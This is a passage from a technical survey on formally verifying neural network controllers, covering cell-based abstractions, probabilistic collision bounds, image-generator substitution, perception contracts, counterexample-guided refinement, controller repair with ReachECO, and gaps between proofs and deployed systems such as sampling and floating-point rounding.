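A simpler model can replace the state space instead of the controller. The method divides a bounded state space into boxes, called cells. If the controller selects from a finite list of actions, a network verifier can determine every action that the network selects anywhere in a given cell c. For each of these actions, the method computes a set containing all states that the plant can reach from c, and draws an arrow from c to every cell that this set touches. The closed loop is safe if no path in the resulting finite graph leads from a starting cell to an unsafe one.

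The result is sound only if A(c) includes every action the network can take in cell c. Suppose the network goes left in states below 0.1 and right in all others. At the centre of the cell from 0 to 1 it goes right, so a graph built from cell centres would contain only arrows to the right from this cell. It would miss a run that starts at 0.05 and goes left, possibly into an unsafe cell. If A(c) contains both actions, every step of a real run from this cell follows an arrow. But some paths in the graph correspond to no real run, because a path can enter a cell at one edge and leave as if it had been at another. Such paths can produce spurious counterexamples.

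In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) extend the method to plants that behave randomly. Under a yes-or-no analysis, such a system counts as unsafe if any sequence of random events leads to an accident, however unlikely. They instead compute an upper bound on the probability of an accident.

Their model is a Markov decision process, in which each step consists of a choice followed by a random outcome. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, and let Cᵢ(c, a) be all the cells where outcome i of action a can lead from cell c. The bound P(c) is 1 for every cell that touches the unsafe set. For the others it is

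P(c) = max over a ∈ A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ ∈ Cᵢ(c, a) of P(c′)).

The outer maximum takes the worst action the network might choose in the cell, and the inner maximum takes the worst cell the system might land in. Both can only raise the value, so P(c) is at least as high as the true probability for every state in c.

To illustrate this, the paper uses an agent on slippery ground. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other three with probability 0.1. Suppose that the worst cells within reach have bounds of 0.02 above, 0.13 to the left, 0.13 to the right and 0 below. The two actions that the network might choose then give

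- up: 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.13 + 0.13 + 0) = 0.04
- right: 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.1 × (0.02 + 0.13 + 0) = 0.106.

The bound for the whole cell is 0.106 even if the network goes right only in one corner of it. Splitting the cell confines the higher bound to that corner.

### The probability of a near mid-air collision

Katz and colleagues applied the method to aircraft networks loosely based on ACAS X, each with five layers of 25 ReLUs. In their model, the pilot responds to an advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The other aircraft accelerates upwards at an eighth of gravity, downwards at the same rate, or not at all, each with equal probability.

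The probability of a near mid-air collision is provably below 0.0605 from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft might come too close horizontally. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst cell, both aircraft are descending fast, with the intruder about 660 feet below. If both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473, and simulations gave similar but slightly lower values.

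Getting below the trivial bound of 1 required many small cells in the right places. The program splits a cell when the states it might reach next have very different collision probabilities. In a simpler version of the problem, where the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second, a lower threshold for splitting had this effect:

| Split if probabilities differ by more than | Cells | Time (s) | Bound on collision probability |
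|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 340,000 | 157 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |

Also splitting cells in which the choice of action matters lowered the bound only to 0.0268 and took four times as long.

The guarantee depends on the model's probabilities as much as on the network. The model samples the pilot's acceleration independently every second, so five wrong responses in a row have a probability of 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A real pilot who misreads an advisory may well keep flying the wrong way for several seconds, which the bound does not cover.

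The number of cells can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. These networks have four inputs, and Katz and colleagues expect the method to scale poorly to controllers that take images.

### Controllers that are already finite

Cells in which the network might output any of several actions make the bounds looser, but a designer can avoid them. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) trains networks that must output a single action for each box of a grid. These networks earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary networks, and training took only a few seconds longer. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) builds a finite model of the plant under all continuous piecewise affine controllers and works out which affine pieces are safe in each cell. During training, it adjusts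 the network's weights so that the network can represent only the safe pieces.

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, describe a controller that is finite throughout. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. It compares each input with a list of thresholds and records the answers as bits. With thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, an input of 0.4 becomes 1, 1, 0.
2. The bits pass through two layers of lookup tables. Each table reads six bits and outputs the bit that it stores for that combination.
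3. For each action variable, the controller counts the ones in a group of output bits and looks up the value that belongs to this count.

With these thresholds, all inputs from 0 up to but not including 1 produce the same bits and therefore the same action. The thresholds divide the state space into cells, and evaluating the controller once gives the exact action for a whole cell, so the verifier needs no bounds on the controller and no ε.

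Kresse and Lampert designed these controllers to run fast and use little energy on small chips. With 63 thresholds per input and 1,024 tables per layer, the controllers performed about as well as ordinary networks on four of five simulated robot tasks. On the fifth, which involves a running robot called HalfCheetah, their median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for an ordinary network.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses such controllers for closed-loop proofs and repairs those that fail. The verifier propagates boxes of states and splits each box wherever it crosses a threshold, so every piece lies in one cell and has one exact action. Only the plant's motion has to be over-approximated. As in ordinary set propagation, the proof extends to all time once the boxes stop growing.

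The number of cells still grows quickly with the number of inputs. Sixty-three thresholds divide each input into 64 intervals, which gives 4,096 cells for two inputs and about 69 billion for six. The verifier only has to examine cells that the system might reach, but a large reachable set can overlap very many cells.

### An image generator in place of the camera

Even a tiny 8 × 16 image has 128 pixels, far too many inputs for a grid of cells. The property is also hard to specify, because it should hold for every image the camera could take from a given position, and nobody knows how to write that set of images as constraints on pixels.

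Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with an image generator. This is a network G(s, z) that produces an image from the state s and a few extra numbers z, called latent variables. The latent variables represent whatever else affects the image, such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives

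action = π(G(s, z)),

a network with a small number of inputs that existing verifiers can handle.

In the test, an aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The state consists of its sideways position p and its heading error θ. The controller estimates both from the image and steers by −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where the hats mark estimates. The two state variables and two latent variables give the joined network four inputs instead of 128.

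Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. A second network was trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, and the generator was trained to produce images that the second network misclassified as real. Most verifiers did not support the resulting generator's structure, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. This step needs no error bound because the proof uses only the smaller generator, and only the match between its images and the real ones matters.

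They divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle in each, over all permitted latent variables. With these images, the controller provably keeps the aircraft on the runway from any sideways position if the heading error is reasonably small. If the initial heading error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and never leaves it.

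### Joining several steps into one network

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) finds that this method greatly overestimates the reachable set. As in set propagation, keeping separate ranges for the state and the steering angle loses track of which angles go with which states. Rounding the result up to whole cells after every step adds more states that the aircraft never reaches.

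They address the separate ranges through composition, which adds the plant's equations to the joined generator and controller so that the bounds relate the next state directly to the current one. To round less often, they unroll the loop by placing several control steps in one network, much as CLIPPER does for controllers that read the state. For the taxiing aircraft, the original method ends with a reachable set of 661 cells. Composition reduces it to 383, and unrolling two steps reduces it to 240.

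The choice of verifier matters for composition. α,β-CROWN failed on the taxiing problem because its initial bounds were so loose that they allowed steering angles beyond 90 degrees, which left the tangent in the plant's equations without a finite bound. Cai and colleagues instead used an exact method for ReLU networks, with a linear approximation of the plant and a bound on the approximation error.

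Their second test is a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle, using a convolutional network to process the images. They divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells. In simulation, 3,463 of these cells led to unsafe runs. Single-step analysis could not prove any of the remaining cells safe, even those where the car is far away and almost stationary. Each cell is 0.6 metres wide, and such a car moves only a few millimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds. But a car that starts near the edge of its cell can still cross into the next one, and the analysis then treats every position in that cell as possible. Over repeated steps, the car in the analysis can therefore advance 0.6 metres at a time until it reaches the obstacle.

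Two-step analysis proved 384 cells safe and three-step analysis proved 2,669, which left 3,868 undecided. Running the controller at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz reduced the undecided share from 39% to 3.5%, because the car then moves further between roundings. The slower controller did slightly worse in simulation, with 4.4% more unsafe cells. In a separate test of a controller with transformer layers, three-step analysis proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided.

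### Images that the generator cannot produce

These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the permitted latent variables. Cai and colleagues say that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. For a fixed state, only two of the taxiing generator's inputs can vary, so its images form a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. A real photograph will almost never lie exactly on that surface, and photographs taken on other runways, in other weather or at other times of day may be much further from it.

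Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of each latent variable from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the range. The narrower range makes the proof easier, but it also excludes any realistic images that only the removed values produce.

To measure the gap, they used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. The generator's recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance, where a distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from black to white. Measuring recall showed that a rival generator could produce only views between the dashes of the centre line, and that narrowing the latent range had reduced recall only slightly.

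Recall measures the gap without including it in the proof. The substitution rule shows what a proof would need. If every real image lies within a distance r of some generated image for the same state, it is enough to verify the controller on

G(s, z) + n, for every change n of size at most r.

Katz and colleagues leave this combination to future work. It would also require a value of r that holds for all real images, but recall describes only the training images.

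### Bounding the estimate instead of the image

Many camera-based controllers first estimate the state from the image and then choose an action from the estimate. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, leave out the image and model the estimate as the true state plus a bounded error:

x̂ = x + e.

For the taxiing controller, errors of e_p in position and e_θ in heading change the steering by at most 0.74·|e_p| + 0.44·|e_θ|. Errors of 1 metre and 5 degrees therefore change it by up to 2.94 degrees. Lin and colleagues solve a differential equation to find all starting states from which the worst possible errors could lead to failure. They applied the method to the taxiing aircraft and to a rover with a neural controller.

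They argue that the model loses no generality, because the error bounds can always be made large enough to contain every error that occurs in use. But someone has to know how large to make them, and if a reflection on a wet runway causes an error outside the bounds, the proof no longer applies. If the bounds are very large, the controller may not be able to cope with the worst errors they allow.

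Perception contracts describe the error more precisely by letting it depend on the state. A contract M assigns a set M(x) of permitted estimates to each state x. Let I be an invariant set without unsafe states. The safety proof then has two parts:

- Conformance: for every x in I and every environment under consideration, the estimate lies in M(x).
- Safety: for every x in I and every x̂ in M(x), the next state f(x, π(x̂)) is in I.

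The safety condition doesn't involve the camera, so a solver can prove it, but the conformance condition depends on the whole chain from the scene to the estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that this chain is so complex that researchers check conformance empirically, on recorded inputs and outputs.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses such contracts for an aircraft that lands by camera (6 state variables) and a drone that flies through a series of gates (12 state variables). Its algorithm adjusts the contract using both the data and the safety requirement. The analysis identifies the states and environments in which the contract supports a safe landing, and it can reveal conditions that may violate the safety requirement, such as a sun low on the horizon.

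If such a test uses 10,000 independent, randomly chosen images and all of them satisfy the contract, the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The taxiing controller reads one image per second, so it could still violate the contract about once per hour of taxiing. The bound holds only for the conditions in which the test images were taken.

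## What a failed proof means, and how to refine or repair

A verifier can fail to prove a safety property in three ways. It may find a real violation, which the system can produce, and only this result shows that the system is unsafe. It may find a spurious counterexample, which exists only in its approximation of the system. Or it may reach no answer, because time ran out or its bounds stayed too loose.

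### Telling the results apart

Replaying a candidate violation on the original system shows whether it is real. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) defines this test for a network N whose output must not exceed c. The verifier analyses a simpler network N̄ with N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every permitted input x. An input with N̄(x) > c is a candidate violation, which is real if N(x) > c as well and spurious if N(x) ≤ c.

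The organisers of the network verifier competition replay every input submitted as a counterexample on a fixed reference version of the network. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance in the constraints, so a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must now meet the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but its answer no longer counts against another tool's proof.

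Replaying a counterexample on the network alone shows only whether the network violates the open-loop query. If that query is sufficient but not necessary for safety, as with a control envelope, the network can violate it while the system stays safe. Confirming a real safety violation then requires a closed-loop run from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one.

*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how common each result is. In one example, an underwater vehicle has to stay within a permitted range of distances from a pipe for 30 seconds. The paper divides the vehicle's starting states into 2,000 regions, and the verifier Verisig proved 141 of them safe. In 896 others, at least one of 100 sampled starting states led to a failure. The remaining 963 regions had neither a proof nor a known failure. For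 the Mountain Car problem, only 11 of 900 regions were undecided.

### Refining the approximation

If a verifier returns a spurious counterexample or no answer, it can make its approximation more precise and try again. Splitting the region is often enough. For the "less robust" double pendulum in the closed-loop competition, CORA stopped without an answer after 5.6 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach proved the property after splitting the starting box into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach after splitting it into 72.

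A spurious counterexample can also show where the bounds need tightening. This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. In the version that *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes, the verifier merges neurons to get a smaller network, replays any counterexample on the original, and refines the small network if the counterexample is spurious. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1:

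N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x) + ReLU(2.9x).

The property is N(x) ≤ 7.5. Merging all three neurons into copies of the largest gives

N̄(x) = 3·ReLU(3x),

which reaches 9 at x = 1. The real output there is 6.9, so the counterexample is spurious. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses the counterexample to choose which neuron to separate, namely the one whose contribution the merging changed most. Here merging raised the first neuron's output from 1 to 3 and the third's only from 2.9 to 3. Separating the first neuron gives ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(3x), which is at most 7. This proves the property with two neurons instead of three.

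If the proof relies on an inductive invariant, refinement can mean strengthening the invariant. When a candidate set fails because some of its states can leave it in one step, the verifier can remove those states and check again, since other states may lead to the ones it removed. This works only as long as all the starting states remain in the set.

### When refinement must end

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that refining a merged network always terminates, because in the worst case it restores the original network. The merging has saved no work in that case.

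Splitting a continuous region has no such natural end. The loop is sure to end if the property holds everywhere with a margin of at least μ > 0 and the bounds on a box of width w are wrong by at most L·w, because every box of width μ/L or less then has a proof. With μ = 0.1 and L = 2, boxes 0.05 wide are small enough. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, this takes 20 boxes for one variable and 160,000 for four. If the margin is zero, as for v² − 2v + 1 ≥ 0, the splitting can go on forever. *Fanoos* (2020), a tool that explains learned systems by a similar refinement, includes a stopping rule because its loop would not otherwise end.

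Strengthening an invariant can also go on forever, as in the one-variable system with limited actions, where the bound moved towards 0.75 without reaching it. The process must end if the state space consists of finitely many cells and each round removes at least one.

### Why changing the last action is not enough

When the violation is real, no refinement will produce a proof, and the controller has to change. The simplest repair would forbid the action that leads into the unsafe state. That action may come too late to matter, as an example with the cruise-control model from the section on envelopes shows. The car can brake at up to 100 and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds:

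| Step | Gap | Closing speed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 80 | Coast |
| 1 | 30 | 80 | Full braking |
| 2 | 22.5 | 70 | Full braking |
| 3 | 16 | 60 | Full braking |
| 4 | 10.5 | 50 | Full braking |
| 5 | 6 | 40 | Full braking |
| 6 | 2.5 | 30 | Full braking |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | Collision |

The car takes the best available action at every step from 1 through 6. Its mistake was coasting at step 0, when full braking would have left a gap of 6. The state at step 1 is in the losing set, which contains every state from which no sequence of available actions can avoid unsafe states forever. For this car, those are the states where the gap is no larger than the stopping distance.

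A one-step repair therefore requires knowing the losing set in advance. For example, *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) corrects a special type of network at a single counterexample while preserving its earlier safety guarantees. This correction helps only if a better action still exists in the counterexample state.

### How ReachECO finds a repair

ReachECO, Kresse and colleagues' repair method, searches backwards from the failure to find the right moment to intervene. It works on controllers that take one fixed action in each cell of the state space, such as weightless controllers.

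1. Forward analysis propagates boxes of states under the current controller. A box fails if the system might become unsafe before the next reading, or if the next states might touch the known part of the losing set. At the start, this known part may contain only the unsafe states.
2. The search tries other actions from the failing box, looking for one that is safe for one step.
3. If there is none, the search moves to the box one step earlier and looks for a continuation that is safe for two steps, then three steps from the box before that, and so on.
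4. Once every failure has a safe continuation, a solver chooses new actions for the cells involved. Forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the change affects.

For the car in the table, the box at step 6 fails. No action at step 6 is safe for one step, and no action at step 5 starts a safe two-step continuation, so the search continues back to step 0, where full braking is safe for the required seven steps.

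The continuation has to get longer because it must extend past the original collision. If one safe step were always enough, the search would stop at step 5, where braking avoids a collision for one more step, and the repaired car would then crash as before.

Because boxes are large, one action can lead to several next boxes, and the controller needs an answer for each. A safe continuation of two steps from a box B₀ therefore means:

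there is an action a₀ that is safe from B₀, and
for every next box B₁ there is an action a₁ that is safe from B₁.

The search also finds parts of the losing set. If every available action from a box leads entirely into the known losing set, the search adds the box to that set. Once the set includes the states at step 1, forward analysis detects a failure at step 0, so a search of one step is enough.

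Repairs for different failures can conflict, because all the states in a cell must get the same action. The solver looks for one action per cell that fits all the continuations found so far, and prefers actions close to the original ones. If the solver finds no solution, ReachECO moves some of the failures further back. It returns "unknown" if it can't find a repair even from the starting states.

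ReachECO also detects one kind of spurious counterexample. To save time, forward analysis merges boxes that fall into the same cell. When a merged box fails, ReachECO replays the step without merging. If the failure disappears, it leaves the controller unchanged and keeps those boxes separate from then on. Replaying does not remove failures caused by loose bounds on the plant, so ReachECO may change a controller that was already safe, although the proof for the changed controller is still valid.

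### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem guarantees that if ReachECO returns a controller with a horizon, no run from the starting states becomes unsafe within that horizon. The horizon is infinite if the reachable sets stop growing. The theorem assumes the computed sets contain all of the plant's possible motion, including between readings. In tasks with a goal, the guarantee ends when the system reaches it.

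The termination theorem assumes finitely many cells, actions and steps, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists. There are then only finitely many possible controllers. Each failure produces a requirement that the current controller does not meet, and Kresse and colleagues use this to show that the repairs must end. The theorem gives no useful time limit, since with 11 repair actions and 1,000 cells there can be as many as 12¹⁰⁰⁰ controllers.

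ReachECO is complete only relative to the approximation. If it tries every action, it returns a certified controller whenever some controller with the same cells and actions would pass all the verifier's checks using the final losing set, though it may return a different one. Kresse and colleagues call such an exhaustive search "largely aspirational" because there can be many actions, but they also prove that trying only the actions of one controller that would pass is enough. For the car, full braking alone is a good choice. An answer of "unknown" does not prove that repair is impossible, since a safe controller may need smaller cells, other actions or tighter bounds on the plant.

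### Results on cruise control

Kresse and colleagues trained five weightless controllers for the cruise-control task. Before repair, each controller crashed in 12% to 33% of its 1,000 test drives. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. The starting set contained gaps of up to 100 and included about 96% of the states where the gap is closing but braking can still prevent a collision. With the losing set given in advance, the repair raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

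They compared ReachECO with methods that retrain or patch the controller. The change in the action is on a scale where full braking is 1 and full acceleration is −1:

| Method | Losing set given? | Proved safe? | Time (s) | States with a changed action | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Retraining the weightless controllers | Yes | Yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
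| Retraining a ReLU network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Adding patches to a ReLU network (REASSURE) | Yes | No | 88 | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only repair action | No | Yes | 19 | 12.6% | 0.057 |
| Further reinforcement learning on a ReLU network (STLGym) | No | No | 47 | 41.4% | 0.151 |

The ReLU network crashed in 12.7% of test drives before repair, less often than four of the five weightless controllers. It therefore needed less correction, which partly explains why REASSURE changed so little. The verifier cannot prove REASSURE's patched network safe or unsafe because it does not support that network's structure. STLGym's result is worse, since every version tested still crashed in some runs that started close to the losing set.

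Knowing the losing set makes the search much faster. For gaps of up to 30, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average without learning any of the losing set, 29 seconds when it learned the set during the search, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set. For gaps of up to 100, some continuations had to be at least 11 steps long, so searching over 11 different actions was infeasible without the exact set. The 19-second version therefore uses only full braking.

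### Results on docking and the 2D car

The docking test starts the spacecraft between 70 and 120 metres from the target in each direction, a larger area than in the competition. The analysis followed the sets for more than 850 steps, until all had reached the docking area. ReachECO certified all three controllers, in 15, 23 and 65 minutes. One needed no changes, and another needed changes in only five cells. The third had violated the speed limit in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting area, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

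This result shows that a controller for this task can be verified over the full range of distances, whereas the learned certificates described earlier reached only 11 metres. It does not settle the competition's docking benchmark, because the controllers verified here are newly trained weightless ones and the benchmark has a different controller.

The 2D car has to drive around two obstacles. Its original controller had no unsafe run in 1,000 simulations, but forward analysis found a possible violation at the third step. ReachECO certified the controller after 42 seconds by changing the steering in 39 of 40,000 cells. The simulated runs almost never visit some of these cells, so they can't show whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the bounds were too loose.

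All of these systems have at most four state variables. Kresse and colleagues say larger systems are the main challenge, because they make both verification and the search for continuations harder.

### Retraining and its risks

Retraining changes weights that affect the network's behaviour in many states, so fixing one region can spoil another. Lu and colleagues measured this by repairing their controllers with simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes to the weights and mostly keeps the improvements. For the underwater vehicle, the search removed all sampled failures from 730 of the 896 failing regions, but 9 of the 141 proved regions lost their proof. For Mountain Car, it did the same for 189 of 523 failing regions, and 29 of 366 proved regions lost their proof. A region that lost its proof may still be safe, because Verisig can fail to prove safe regions.

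The repair method ISAR rejects any change that makes a sampled run from a protected region fail. In both tests, every region that had been proved safe was still proved safe after the repair. This protection had no downside for the underwater vehicle, where ISAR also fixed 730 regions, but ISAR fixed only 123 on Mountain Car. Sampled runs do not guarantee that a region stays safe, so ISAR runs the verifier again at the end.

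Repeated retraining may also never finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies a loop that finds a counterexample, adjusts the weights to remove it and checks again. The paper proves that the loop ends for linear models and single ReLU neurons if the verifier always returns the worst violation. The loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. The paper leaves open whether it always ends for full networks with bounded inputs.

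The simplest example from Boetius and colleagues shows why the choice of counterexample matters. A model with one weight θ computes θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, so θ must be at least 1. Each repair sets θ to the smallest value that fixes all the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, θ never gets past 1/2 and the loop never ends. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, one repair is enough. In experiments, however, they found no practical disadvantage in using any counterexample the verifier found. On the larger networks this was usually faster, because finding the worst violation takes longer.

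Retraining also has advantages. If the verifier checks the whole controller again, it will catch any new failure, and in the cruise-control comparison both loops of verification and supervised retraining ended with a proof. Accepting some losses can also leave more of the system proved. On Mountain Car, the number of proved regions rose from 366 to 485 with the unprotected search and to 469 with ISAR.

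Retraining can improve a controller's behaviour more broadly than a local patch, which leaves the rest of that behaviour unchanged. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) start with a network and a backup controller that takes over whenever it predicts danger. Frequent switching between the two worsens performance, so they retrain the network on data from the backup controller to reduce or eliminate the backup's interventions, while keeping the network as close as possible to the original. Retraining also works for ordinary networks, which have no finite list of cells for ReachECO to change.

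## Where soundness can be lost between the proof and the running system

When a controller passes its final check, the proof covers a written property, a set of equations for the plant and a network that computes with real numbers, and it assumes that the verifier has no bugs. The running system differs from this description in several places, and each difference is a link in the chain from P₀ to Pₙ that needs its own argument.

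### What the ACAS Xu properties leave out

Researchers have tested verifiers on the same ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks since 2017, when Guy Katz and colleagues published them together with Reluplex, an early network verifier. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

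Ladner and colleagues apply four of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives the 186 problems in the verifier competition. In 2026 the tools proved 139 of them and found violations in the other 47.

Even the true ones prove little about collisions. Property 3 covers states in which

- the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead, and flying almost exactly towards the aircraft
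- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score in these states. But the two aircraft close at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, a network that gives its first warning here satisfies the property and still allows the collision.

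Extending the property to greater distances would not be enough. A network could alternate every second between weak left and weak right, which are turns of 1.5 degrees per second. It would pass at any distance because it never outputs "clear of conflict". At 1,000 feet per second, ten seconds of alternating turns would move the aircraft about 130 feet sideways, while a steady weak left would move it 1,300 feet. An open-loop query checks one advisory at a time, so it cannot distinguish alternating turns from a steady turn.

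In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list this cumulative effect of many decisions among the main obstacles to verifying collision avoidance. They report that about 50 properties of ACAS Xu have been verified, and ask whether anyone could verify the safety of such a system as a whole. They tested this on a simplified game in which two aircraft fly towards each other and choose a vertical acceleration at every step. The intruder tries to hit the other aircraft, which can accelerate slightly harder.

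Genin and colleagues call a state critical if the aircraft can still avoid every possible attack, but only by choosing a suitable action immediately. A controller that chooses such an action in every critical state avoids all collisions, so this open-loop condition is sufficient for safety. They divided the states into 23.2 million cubes, of which 185,000 were critical, and trained a network with two layers of 16 neurons. The solver Z3 proved the condition for only 21,400 critical cubes, about 12%, and found counterexamples in over 90% of the others. Some of these may be harmless, because the condition rounds the permitted accelerations conservatively. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube, so random test flights would have missed most of the counterexamples.

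A control envelope closes this gap in the same way, but someone still has to write the property correctly. Sasaki and colleagues' description of the VerticalCAS benchmark gives the advised climb rates in feet per second instead of feet per minute, so "climb at least 1500 ft/s" would require the aircraft to climb faster than sound.

### Between two readings

A discrete-time proof covers only the states at the control steps, not the motion between them. *Closing the Loop*, for example, defines a system as safe if no state at a step is unsafe.

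Take a robot that moves along a line with a wall at position 1. Once per second its controller reads the position p and velocity v, and it holds the acceleration a = −2v until the next reading. Suppose that one reading gives p = 0.9 and v = 0.8. The acceleration is then −1.6, and for the next second

p(t) = 0.9 + 0.8t − 0.8t².

At t = 1 the robot is at 0.9 again, with velocity −0.8. The controller commands +1.6, and a second later the robot is back at 0.9 with velocity 0.8. This cycle repeats forever, so the robot is at 0.9, a safe position, at every reading. But half a second after the first reading, p(t) is 1.1, so the robot has hit the wall.

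A safety margin makes the discrete proof sound. If the speed never exceeds V and the readings are T seconds apart, every moment is at most T/2 from a reading, so the robot is always within VT/2 of a position at a reading. It is therefore enough to prove that

p ≤ 1 − VT/2 at every reading.

Here the margin is 0.4, and the robot fails the check. With readings every 0.1 seconds and the same top speed, the margin would be 0.04. Tools that enclose the plant's continuous motion do not need the margin.

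Forward Euler steps, which the ARCH competition uses for its discrete-time versions, also introduce errors at the readings themselves. In the cruise-control benchmark, each Euler step moves the lead car at the speed it had at the start of the step, although the car is slowing down. After five seconds, this places the lead car roughly 0.5 metres too far ahead, which is dangerous because the gap looks larger than it is. The benchmark has about 15 metres to spare, so the verdict does not change, but a property with a smaller margin would need a bound on this error.

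Treating a sampled controller as a continuous one, as the tool immrax does, can change the verdict completely. Let the plant be dx/dt = u and the controller u = −25x. If the controller acts continuously, x shrinks towards zero from any starting state. If it reads the state every 0.1 seconds and holds its action, then

x(k+1) = x(k) − 0.1 × 25·x(k) = −1.5·x(k).

Starting from 0.5, the sampled version moves to −0.75 and then to 1.125, outside a safe range of −1 to 1, while the continuous version stays safe. In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, only the sampled version was safe.

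### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the computer that runs it uses floating-point numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and the computer rounds after every operation.

Rounding can destroy a property that holds for real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). It never decreases over the real numbers, but its 32-bit version sometimes does. Arithmetic with three significant digits shows why:

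- For x = 9.04, the sum 10.04 rounds to 10.0, and 9.04/10.0 = 0.904.
- For x = 9.06, the sum 10.06 rounds to 10.1, and 9.06/10.1 rounds to 0.897.

The input has grown, but the output has shrunk. A proof over the real numbers that the output never decreases as the input grows would be correct, but it would not apply to the program.

The result of a sum can also depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0, because the computer cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run.

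Numerical errors can invalidate a verifier's results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard constructed images that violated robustness guarantees a verifier had given. They concluded that a verifier gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks if it does not model floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues designed a network that misled verifiers through numerical errors in the verifiers' optimisation software.

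Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the network computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for a simple sum of constants, so a verifier that makes no numerical errors can still miss outputs of the deployed program.

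Researchers have built image classifiers with hidden behaviour that depends on the precision or order of the computer's operations. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. On a graphics processor, increasing the number of images processed together from one to ten raised another's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on these networks. All ten missed both the behaviour triggered by precision and the hardest of three versions triggered by the order of additions. None of the eight software and hardware set-ups they tried triggered that version, but a practically sound verifier has to cover every order that could occur.

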